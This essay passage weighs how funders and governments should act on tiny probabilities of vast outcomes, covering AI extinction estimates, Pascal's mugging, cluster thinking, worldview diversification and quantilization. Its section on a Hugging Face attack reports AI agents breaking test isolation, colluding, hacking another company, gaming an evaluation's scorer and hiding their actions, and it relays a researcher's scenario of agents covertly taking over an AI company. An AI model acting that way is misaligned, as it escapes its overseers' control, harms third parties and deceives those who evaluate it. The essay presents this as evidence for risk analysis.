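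Kruus also questions whether the distant future will be good. Longtermists' calculations assume that lives will on average be well worth living for at least 100 million years, but he cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Someone wholly ignorant of whether the far future will be good or bad would have to leave it out of the calculation, and Kruus finds that existential-risk work would then be less cost-effective than some global health charities. His paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but the $12,500 figure above suggests the same for private donors. A government that values each life at $10 million could still justify funding the work.

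### Can governments use these probabilities?

Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued against basing policy on such estimates in their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*.

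They consider how anyone could justify such a number. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory predicts what an advanced AI would do. That leaves personal judgement, which they say people present as if it were measurement. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a judgement that reasonable people can reject.

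A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of a set of rare events has a true probability of 0.01%, and a forecaster always says 1%. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and what happens, the mistake adds about 0.0001 to the average penalty, too little to notice beside errors on ordinary questions. A thousand such questions would expose the mistake, because the forecaster would expect about ten of the events to happen and very likely none would, but nobody can score a thousand forecasts of human extinction.

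Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they start to resemble religious arguments. One answer is to forecast smaller events, whose outcomes people can check. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Checking such forecasts could show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate, although someone could be right about smaller events and wrong about extinction.

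A government that refuses to use a probability also still has to decide what to do. If it allows companies to build whatever they like, it acts as though the risk were too low to justify stopping them. It may be more useful to ask which policies make sense across the whole range of estimates. Suppose a rule that requires companies to report serious AI incidents would remove a thousandth of the risk. It would save about 10,000 lives in expectation at the sceptics' 0.12%, and 1.6 million at the concerned group's 20%. The rule is probably worth its cost at either estimate.

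A long halt to AI development would cost far more, so whether it was worthwhile could depend on which group was right. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Their preferences may also reflect concern about smaller harms.

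Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that don't depend on accepting a particular probability. Their argument is a reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't support using zero. The thousandth assumed in the example is no better grounded than the risk it multiplies, so a robust policy should also have observable benefits, such as fewer security failures.

### When a safety argument is wrong

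Reassuring probabilities can be unreliable too. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and others feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years, on Earth and on much denser stars, without destroying them. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* compares the worry about the collider with concern about AI, since in both cases people have to decide how large a chance of destruction would outweigh the benefits.

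In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the probability in a safety report holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the probability of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, which is 100 times the reported figure and accounts for nearly all the risk. Serious mistakes in published work are common enough for this to matter. Journals retract some papers, and Ord and colleagues argue that many other flawed papers are never caught.

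This doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. The one-in-1,000 figure is a judgement about the risk if the report's argument is wrong, and it may be much too high if there was little reason to fear the collider in the first place. A second argument that relied on different physics would reduce the chance that both were wrong to one in 100 million, if their errors were independent.

The formula affects tiny probabilities most. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a trillion has to be almost perfectly sure of their reasoning. But the formula also lowers high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being sound, and the risk is 0.1% if it isn't. The overall probability is then about 5%, a tenth of the 50% the argument implies.

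### The case for haste

The same arithmetic can justify building AI faster. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and compared those deaths to murder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters associate rapid progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases.

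If everyone alive had about 40 years left and rapid progress added ten, a person who counted only the years lived by people now alive would accept up to a 20% chance of immediate extinction for the extra ten, because 80% of 50 years is 40. That assumes nobody would gain the extra years without rapid progress. If delay only postpones the benefits, the case for accepting so much risk is weaker.

About 60 million people die each year. If an advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it for a year would result in 60 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If there were only a 1% chance that AI would prevent the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.0075 percentage points would be enough.

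Counting future people changes the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed in settling space. Every delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that is only a small part of the value of a future lasting billions of years. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. For a future of a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion.

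Someone who wants AI built quickly could also use astronomical numbers. A delay might allow a more reckless company to build the technology first, or leave humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI could have removed. With $10^{24}$ lives at stake, a change of one in $10^{20}$ in extinction risk outweighs 1,000 deaths, whether delay raises the risk or lowers it. Nobody can estimate the effects of a delay that precisely, so each side can get the answer it wants by choosing which remote possibilities to include.

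### Evidence from the Hugging Face attack

Until recently, much of the case for AI catastrophe consisted of arguments about systems that nobody had built. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to more than 1,000 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

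OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including some that recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program might catch them cheating. Agents had also disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

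The investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR writes that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR didn't check them.

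Even so, the agents' messages are a different kind of evidence from an expert's estimate or a company's warning, because they exist regardless of what anyone hoped to gain by describing them. They show that some AI agents will cooperate without permission, break into another company's systems and try to conceal what they have done. A sceptic who thought such behaviour would remain hypothetical should now take arguments that depend on it more seriously.

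It is less clear how much that should change someone's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that an incident like this was five times as likely in a world heading for such a catastrophe as in one that wasn't. Bayes' theorem would then raise a credence of 0.12% to about 0.6%, one of 1% to about 5%, and one of 20% to about 56%. If careless testing would have made the attack equally likely in both worlds, none of these credences should change.

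One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, draws a much stronger conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she gives her personal view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with known cases of AI agents cheating six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months, bring later models into the group and eventually control the company's work. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems.

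Commenters under Cotra's post ask how a takeover would happen, and one doubts that "rogue agency" accurately describes systems trying very hard to complete a task. The attack is evidence for the early part of her story. METR found that the agents aimed to pass a test, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended. The report doesn't show that they aimed to gain lasting power, could have resisted a determined effort to remove them or had any means of killing people. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also trained in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a dangerous virus requires many delicate physical steps, any of which could fail.

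We also can't tell from the incident how much a donation or a law would reduce the risk of extinction, but people can study the failures involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to record them systematically. With such records, a funder could test whether better isolation stops agents from communicating, and pay for the methods that work.

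## Which decision procedures are harder to exploit, and what do they miss?

A funder often has to decide before anyone can test a claim, and some of the people asking for money will be mistaken, biased or lying. Ceilings and thresholds change how the funder values a gamble. Other procedures limit what the funder counts as evidence, or how much it can spend on the basis of a single argument.

### Refusing threats in advance

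Yudkowsky's stranger threatens to kill people unless he gets five dollars. Making the threat takes a little time and carries some risk of arrest, which he would pay $k$ dollars to avoid. If the victim pays with probability $r$, the threat is worth making only if $5r > k$. If the victim has decided never to pay and the stranger believes this, $r$ is zero, so he has no reason to make the threat even if $k$ is tiny.

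The victim has to decide to refuse before any threat arrives, tell people, and then keep to the decision. Keeping to it is hard for someone who maximises expected value, because paying may have the higher expected value once the stranger has made the threat. A firm policy or a law against paying ransoms can help. The benefit comes entirely from deterring threats, and refusing a stranger who never heard of the policy deters nobody unless others learn of the refusal.

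The commitment in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* still does not rule out paying Bostrom's mugger, because he offers a trade that would benefit both sides. A person who also refused offers based on promises would have to turn down most jobs, since employers promise to pay later too.

Warnings differ from threats. Balfour's stranger in the pub doesn't say that he will release the plague himself, and ignoring him would not discourage the people who might. A blackmailer can exploit this difference by disguising a threat as a warning, saying that somebody else will kill the hostages unless the blackmailer gets five dollars to prevent it. The listener then has to work out whether the speaker controls the danger. Even honest statements can be hard to classify. For example, a company that says it will move abroad if a law passes is making both a forecast and a threat.

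### Evidence from somewhere else

A funder can also decide not to move money based on a claimant's words and numbers alone. It asks what should be observable now if the claim is true, and looks for that evidence or pays someone with no stake in the answer to look. It then compares the forecast with how similar forecasts turned out.

One comment under the same LessWrong post compares the mugger with a cryonics company, which freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both ask for money now and promise extra life later, but the company can point to other customers, some scientific work and a life insurer that will deal with it. This is better than nothing, though outside evidence has to bear on the part of the claim that is in doubt, which here is revival. The insurer pays out when the customer dies, whether or not anyone ever revives them, so its involvement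 is evidence that the company is a real business but little evidence about whether revival will work.

Another commenter states the rule mathematically. If the evidence stays the same and only the number in the claim grows, the claim's expected value must stay below some limit. The mugger would then need more evidence to exceed it. Someone replying to a similar proposal asks where the limit should be. If it equals the value of 20 happy years, muggers can take nearly everything a person owns, but if it is much lower, the same person may see no point in saving for retirement.

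A forecaster can start from how often similar forecasts have come true. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, compares two bets that each seem to have a 50% chance of paying $100, one on a fair coin and the other on whether a little-known business goes public. An investor whose past bets have succeeded only a third of the time has no reason to doubt the coin's odds, but should doubt the estimate for the business. If each bet costs $40, the coin bet is still worth buying, but the business bet is not, because at the investor's usual success rate it is worth only about $33.

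For public works, a funder can use Flyvbjerg's figures to add 45% to a typical rail cost estimate without accusing anyone of lying. The record of human extinction warnings is much less useful: none has come true, but no one would have survived to record it if one had. The choice of comparison can also be manipulated. A lobbyist will compare a warning with those of scientists who understood their own field, while an opponent will compare it with failed predictions of doomsday.

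Claimants can also fake independent support, or create the appearance of it by accident. The mistaken deworming figure seemed to have wide support, but everyone who used it was repeating one calculation. A funder therefore has to trace each figure to its origin, which takes time. A funder who requires independent support may also reject a correct warning because only the person giving it understands the danger.

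### Limiting the weight of one argument

A funder can assess a choice from several angles and limit how much each one counts. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), also by Karnofsky, calls this cluster thinking. In sequence thinking, the funder instead multiplies together a single chain of estimates and accepts the result.

Karnofsky applies both methods to a charity that vaccinates children and another that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice, to allow for weak evidence and poor management. They cut the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, for reasons that include expert opinion and the track record of such charities. This leaves a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. Even after these cuts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000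 times higher, and anyone who counts $10^{16}$ future lives can easily produce a gap of that size.

The cluster thinker uses the same information but combines the conclusions instead of multiplying the numbers. One way to write this is

$$\text{support} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad -1 \le s_i \le 1$$

where $s_i$ is how strongly perspective $i$ favours an option and $w_i$ is how reliable that perspective seems. The space calculation favours the space charity, but it is unreliable and gets a small weight. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and past results all favour vaccination. Because $s_i$ can't exceed 1, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty counts no more than an argument that it is ten times as promising.

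Karnofsky's best argument for this concerns people who know that their judgement is impaired. A drunk man with a clever argument for jumping off a roof shouldn't multiply its claimed benefits by his estimate of its reliability, because he is also drunk when he makes that estimate. He should follow a limit that his reasoning can't override. Karnofsky also notes that the operators of a forecasting system would suspect a coding error if one component's output differed from the others' by a factor of $10^{10}$.

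In a comment on the post, Robert Wiblin describes the main drawback of cluster thinking. In his example, a funder gives space colonisation the top mark for its potential but still prefers another charity. Scientists then discover that the universe is $10^{22}$ times larger than previously thought, but the mark can't go any higher, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures occur where the most is at stake. Karnofsky replies that ignoring the discovery could be reasonable, which is true if the estimate of what the space colonisation charity could achieve was already mostly guesswork.

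Nick Beckstead worries about less exotic cases. He thinks an uncertain argument that an action could cause a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh several confident arguments about rudeness and company policy. He also fears that a transparent, well-run opera charity could score too well against an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky himself gives examples of good arguments he had underrated. He at first resisted the case for giving in poor countries and longtermists' views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks, but later came to regard both as extremely important.

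Karnofsky tries to make the method more precise. Each way of looking at a choice gives an estimate, and $u$ is the standard deviation of the changes that a better version of the same model might make to that estimate. In the simplest case, he uses the Bayesian adjustment formula to combine the estimates, weighting each by $1/u^2$.

Karnofsky applies the idea to people who feel unable to assign a probability below one in a million to a charity's claim that it will save $10^{50}$ lives, and so conclude that it saves $10^{44}$ in expectation. If the true figure could be almost anything from zero to $10^{49}$, the calculation hardly changes what they should expect from a donation. Karnofsky wants to be someone who would pay $1 for a reliable $10/N$ chance of saving $N$ lives, but would not give $1 to a stranger who merely claimed he could save them.

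Whether the formula can justify that depends on how the models relate to one another. Beckstead tests it with one estimate of 1,000, give or take 10, and another of 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives 1,089, far below the higher estimate's range. He would usually treat the models as competing and average them by how likely each is to be right, which gives 5,500 if they are equally likely. But with that method, a model that predicts $10^{44}$ lives and has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right adds $10^{35}$ lives to the average, so the mugger's argument works again. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, says that neither treatment can be quite right.

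Karnofsky also uses medians, because the averages of such heavy-tailed distributions are implausibly high. He thinks his points hold for averages too, but he doesn't construct an example. Since expected value is an average, his model explains why someone might distrust the $10^{44}$ figure, but it doesn't show that an expected-value maximiser can ignore it.

Someone who knows that a funder thinks in clusters can influence its decision by supplying more perspectives. If four equally weighted considerations oppose a lobbyist's proposal and one supports it, three new reports that share the lobbyist's main assumption will produce a tie if the funder counts each one separately. The funder can also mislead itself. Helen Toner observes that bringing up another argument when one is refuted looks very much like rationalisation, and Karnofsky admits that he often confuses the two.

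### Dividing the budget

A funder can limit the damage without settling any argument if it first divides its money among worldviews. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how Open Philanthropy did this. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours one kind of giving. The funder puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible and looks for the best grants within each one.

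The choice between funding bednets and helping chickens shows why Open Philanthropy wanted such a rule. Karnofsky estimated that bednets bought an extra year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages spared 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life became 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each. The campaigns would then be 10,000 times better than bednets if a hen-year matters as much as a human year, and worthless if chickens don't matter. Under ordinary expected-value reasoning, a funder with only 1% credence in the first view would give the campaigns the whole budget.

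Diminishing returns are one argument for dividing the money. Karnofsky guesses that in some causes, ten times the money would do only twice as much good. At that rate, if one of ten worldviews were five times as good as each of the others, dividing the budget equally would do 40% more good than putting it all behind the best one. But if the best worldview looked more than nine times as good as each of the others, concentrating the money would do more good. The argument therefore doesn't protect against very large claims, and Karnofsky accepts that it works only for worldviews of roughly similar value.

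In his other argument, people with different values negotiate before they know which of them will be rich. They might all agree that whoever gets the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. Under the same guess about diminishing returns, the rich person would give up about half of what they could otherwise achieve, and everyone else would gain a great deal. The agreement doesn't depend on whose cause has the largest estimated value.

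Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, has also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can support (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its page *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a worldview that includes animals. The organisation generally divides large sums across causes according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, accepting that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. It also thinks smaller donors, or those with firmer convictions, can sensibly choose one area.

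*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) makes this kind of division more exact. Each moral theory gets a share of the money equal to the person's credence in it, and imaginary representatives of the theories can make deals. In one example, Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If each representative spends its half on its favourite charity, the effects cancel out and both value the result at 0, whereas both would value spending all the money on bednets at 3.

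The representatives choose the option with the largest product of their gains, each measured against what would happen without a deal. Here they choose bednets, with a product of $3 \times 3 = 9$. If one theory multiplied all its values by ten, the product for bednets would be $3 \times 30 = 90$, but every other option's product would also rise tenfold, so bednets would still win and the theory would gain nothing by raising the stakes. But a mugger can still make one option look better than everything else *within* a theory. A representative who maximises expected value will then give him its whole share, so with four equal shares he gets a quarter of the budget instead of all of it.

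Literally dividing resources between theories can also waste them. In another of the paper's examples, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, a flood is coming, and there are only enough bricks to block one shaft and save the animals inside it. Someone torn between two theories might use half the bricks on each shaft, which would kill all the animals. Bargaining between the theories rules out that split. However, a funder that keeps its budgets strictly separate may have similar trouble with projects that need most of the money to work.

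Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that negotiation leaves relative values "dangling", because they depend on things like each side's bargaining skill. Fixed budgets have a similar problem. If the last dollar for animals buys 100 hen-years this year and 20 next year, while the last dollar for health buys the same in both, the funder could move a dollar from health to animals this year and back next year, gaining 80 hen-years with no loss to health. Loans between the budgets would capture that gain, but advocates of a worldview who grew more alarmed every year could keep borrowing and never repay.

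Open Philanthropy also considered giving more money to worldviews whose opportunities were outstanding "by their own lights". That makes sense if staff rate those opportunities honestly, but it rewards enthusiastic staff for overrating their own grants. Supporters of a cause can also get a larger share by splitting it. If four worldviews get equal shares and catastrophic risk is one of them, it gets 25%. If its supporters persuade the funder that AI, pandemics and nuclear war are three separate worldviews, there are six shares and they get half. Dividing the money by credence avoids this if the credences of the three parts add up to that of the original. But people tend to judge something more likely when they see its parts listed separately.

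### Stopping short of the highest score

Mild optimisation means choosing a good option without pushing for the highest score. Arbital lists it as a possible remedy for AI systems that would otherwise seek out errors in their goals. One version, which Jessica Taylor called quantilization in 2016, ranks the options, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random. Any particular option is then at most $1/q$ times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole list. If one proposal in 1,000 is a disguised disaster, a funder who draws from the top tenth has at most a 1% chance of picking one.

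In Arbital's example of ten options, picking at random from the five with the highest estimates gives an average true value of about −1.5, compared with −17 for picking the one with the highest estimate and −5 for picking at random from all ten.

When estimates are equally noisy, the same caution saves fewer lives. Suppose 200 proposals save 1,000 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 300 for both the true values and the errors in the estimates. The proposal with the highest estimate saves about 1,580 lives on average, and one drawn at random from the top 20 saves about 1,370. A funder that draws from the top 20 therefore saves around 210 fewer lives per grant, in return for protection it didn't need.

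An applicant can also easily flood a random draw from the top tenth, since adding 25 wildly exaggerated proposals to those 200 would fill the entire top tenth. Arbital warns that an optimiser's search may be drawn to any loophole in the definition of mild optimisation, and makes a similar point about conservative strategies, which stay close to options people have already approved. A funder that stayed close to past grants would exclude most muggers along with most new ideas.

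### Five claims

Consider a funder that receives these requests, each for the price of saving 1,000 lives with bednets:

- A mugger promises to save $10^{24}$ lives, and the funder's credence is $10^{-16}$.
- A lobbyist says that a rule restricting rival companies would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.
- Honest researchers estimate that their work would cut it by one in a million, but could be wrong by a factor of 100.
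- A health charity wants to buy bednets.
- The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, in 1934, wants to look for an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

The table is an illustration based on judgement, not a study. It is based on four equal worldview budgets, with mild optimisation picking at random from the 20 highest of 200 estimates.

| Procedure | Mugger | Lobbyist | Noisy estimate | Bednets | Szilard, 1934 |
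|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply through | Funds | Prefers to nets | Prefers to nets | Ranks last of these four | Depends on guessed odds |
| Refuse threats | Refuses only if he threatens | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Outside evidence and past record | Rejects | Rejects unless outsiders confirm it | Lowers it, perhaps below nets | Funds | Rejects |
| Cluster thinking | Rejects | Probably rejects | Probably ranks below nets | Funds | Rejects, as leading experts disagree |
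| Divided budget | Loses up to a quarter | Loses up to a quarter | Funds from one share | Funds from another share | Funds if one worldview favours it |
| Mild optimisation | 1 in 20 chance | 1 in 20 chance | 1 in 20 chance | Rejects | At most 1 in 20 |

Mild optimisation rejects the nets because it ranks proposals using the same inflated estimates that multiplying through uses. It works better after a check for outside evidence has removed the mugger and the lobbyist. The divided budget protects funding for the nets but can still pay the mugger. Outside evidence and cluster thinking handle the mugger best, but both also reject Szilard.

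In September 1933, *The Times* reported that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had said anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard soon had the idea that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the energy released would multiply. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would work, and one of his main candidates, beryllium, was wrong. By December 1938 he had told the Admiralty that it could drop the patent.

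That month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. According to Szilard, Enrico Fermi still called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw that splitting uranium released extra neutrons. A chain reaction ran in Chicago in December 1942.

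This example doesn't show that a funder should have paid Szilard in 1934. The funder would also have heard from people with equally bold ideas that came to nothing, and Szilard's case stands out because he was right. He was also only partly right about the danger. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the German project never came close.

The radium experiment suggests that running a small test first is better than paying for the whole claim or rejecting it. The experiment cost less than $50,000 in today's money, so the $5.5 million that would save 1,000 lives if spent on nets could instead fund at least 110 tests of that size. GiveWell's post similarly defends modest bets on ideas that are probably flawed, if the bets help people test and improve those ideas and don't crowd out better ones. Pascal could likewise test the mugger's claim by asking for one extra happy day before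 handing over the wallet.

A claimant can abuse a funder's willingness to pay for tests by always asking for one more experiment, so the funder should say beforehand which result would end its support. Even then, a failed test can mislead. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and didn't realise that some of the atoms were splitting. A funder who had paid for a test that year might have abandoned the idea even though the test used uranium, which was the right element.
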